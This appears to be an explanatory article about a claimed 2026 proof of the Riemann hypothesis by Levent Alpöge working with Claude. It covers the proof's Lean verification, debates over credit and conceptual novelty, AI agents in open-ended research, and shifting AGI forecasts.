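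On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many came with computer-checked proofs, but OpenAI said the others could contain errors. The total doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because it leaves out failed attempts. A fixed set of problems gives a better idea of the success rate. In a FrontierMath test on 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, a different model, Astra, solved two within a fixed budget, or about 3%. Because the models are different, the two results don't conflict. A 3% success rate on open problems would be very good for a human mathematician working quickly.

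### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Mathematicians have a formula, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, that estimates how many primes lie below $x$. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the true count, $\pi(x)$, stays close to this estimate:

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

Here $C$ is some constant. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

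Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. The function equals zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on a single line. Mathematicians later proved that the real parts of these other zeros are between 0 and 1. One of OpenAI's October results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that these real parts all stay at least a fixed distance from both 0 and 1.

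On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with an internal version of Claude after about six weeks of work. The proof also covers a generalised version for a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he chose the direction and started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics.

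Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have. The trick is to build a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, with each of these zeros repeated at least $m$ times. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counting repeats. If there are $N$ solutions, then

$$Nm \le d \quad\text{and so}\quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

A low degree and many repeats therefore force $N$ to be small. The method uses calculus to make the zeros repeat, and this doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge instead used a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude worked out that for primes up to $x$, the chain needed about $\sqrt{x}$ links.

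*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the chains then put an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes throughout some ranges of very large numbers. Any zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sum past that limit, so there can't be one. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. But Claude didn't work autonomously. By Alpöge's account, he chose the problem and supplied the analogy with Stepanov, while Claude did much of the technical invention. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he hasn't published his prompts or said how much computation he used, so outsiders can't check this division of credit in detail.

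### Is the proof correct?

They can check the proof itself. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel checks that the logic has no gaps. A Lean proof can still mislead people in three main ways. It might prove an easier statement than the one claimed, it might assume something that nobody has proved, or the kernel might have a bug.

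Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, looked for all three problems and published a log of his results. He confirmed that the theorem matches the standard Lean definition of the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. All 175,187 files compiled without errors. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on an isolated computer exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file. Independently written checkers also accepted the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

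On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library endorsed a statement certifying the proof. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version shortened with Claude's help to about 76,000 lines (Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026)). It also passed independent checks. By 1 December, nobody had found a serious error, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. An error now seems very unlikely, because several checkers written separately by different people would all have to miss it.

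The Clay Institute hasn't yet recognised the problem as solved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, because "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). The open question is mostly who deserves the money, and Bridson called the announcement historic.

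### Does the proof contain a new concept?

Alpöge and Claude's proof clearly solves a stated problem and probably introduces a new method. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but he told the Hindustan Times that Alpöge and Claude's proof seems at first glance to use "completely different ingredients" (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

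It is much less clear whether the proof contains a new concept. Mathematicians call creating new concepts "theory building", and Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. Many researchers had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require a new theory. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say whether this proof contains one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said that "we just don't know what the proof is".

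Attempts to explain the proof have made progress, but not yet on the hardest part. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a 265-page guide with help from several AI models. According to his page on the *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved. Root.cz mentions two complete accounts of more than 1,000 pages each, but AI wrote much of them and no independent mathematician has fully reviewed them.

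The known components, such as theta lifts and Galois representations, all existed before Claude did. This fits Byrnes's claim that mathematicians can usually follow an AI's proof with concepts they already have. Nobody can fully follow this one yet, but its length could explain that just as well as a new concept could. The original code was more than 200 times as long as the shortened version, and Alpöge himself said it was "full of garbage". (Early reports that Claude had also written an unreadable explanation of 250,000 pages aren't evidence either way, because Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge later called the figure a joke.)

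In a year or two, we may be able to tell whether the proof contained a new concept. It did if the clearest explanation of the proof needs a new definition, and mathematicians then use that definition to solve unrelated problems. Even then, it might be hard to decide whether Claude formed the concept or mathematicians did while trying to understand what Claude wrote.

### Questions that nobody has stated

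People chose the question in all of these cases. The closest thing to an exception came in August, when Jarred Sumner asked a research version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this improvement an "unintended byproduct". The resulting paper (Claude, 2026) credits Claude with the argument and Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the work. Noticing that a failed attempt has produced something valuable is part of choosing good questions. But mathematicians already cared about this bound, so Claude didn't have to work out why it mattered.

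The recent results in physics also address questions that physicists had been asking for decades. Inc. Russia reports that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used Astra to develop a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. It also reports that Nathaniel Craig used it to work on a way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid, a problem that physicists have worked on for more than 50 years. Other researchers are still discussing the first result, and Craig says that his own needs more work before anyone can use it.

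Most research doesn't come with such a precise question, or with a program that can recognise the right answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases is a very small sample, the models are older than Astra and Opus 5.5, and authors may prefer the answers they found themselves. Still, the agents failed even though they were given the questions. This suggests that success at mathematics with automatic checking may not carry over to research where somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

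In experimental science, it can also be hard to tell where an idea came from. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years, and that the group says it shared its findings with Claude. If those findings contained the main idea, Claude may have done useful work without making the discovery. This would be the same leakage problem as in the Einstein test, but with the knowledge coming from other researchers' unpublished work instead of a modern book.

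### Superintelligence claims and new forecasts

Two days after Alpöge's announcement, Elon Musk wrote that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived". El Cronista (2026) notes that he didn't name a model or give specific evidence, and LeCun replied with his comparison to teenage drivers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was slightly more cautious, writing that superintelligence "is arriving". He argued that if AI can help solve a problem this hard, its main constraints are specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation (Anews).

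The proof doesn't support Musk's claim, because superintelligence would have to cover practically every field, and this was one result in one field, with an expert choosing the approach. Wang's argument is better, because a system that can solve problems this hard might also be able to improve AI. But his list of constraints leaves out the ability to choose good questions, and there is still little evidence that current systems have it. Experiments are also a serious constraint, since an AI can't make cells grow faster.

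The proof is stronger evidence that forecasters had underestimated AI's mathematical ability. Some had predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would remain unsolved until 2035. A month before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI might solve it together by 2050.

Forecasts of AGI have also changed, though not always because of the proof. In October, before Alpöge had finished, Hassabis shortened his estimate from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. Shane Legg, also at Google DeepMind, reportedly raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Inc. Russia links Legg's increase to the scientific results of late November, including the Riemann proof.

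Legg's odds on AGI by 2028 rose from even to about 1.9 to 1. If only these results changed his mind, he must think they were nearly twice as likely to occur if AGI arrives by 2028 than if it doesn't. An update of that size seems reasonable, because the results are strong evidence about solving hard problems but little evidence of whether a system can learn a job over several months or do it without supervision. However, Inc. Russia doesn't quote Legg's reasons, and he may also know of unpublished work at Google DeepMind.
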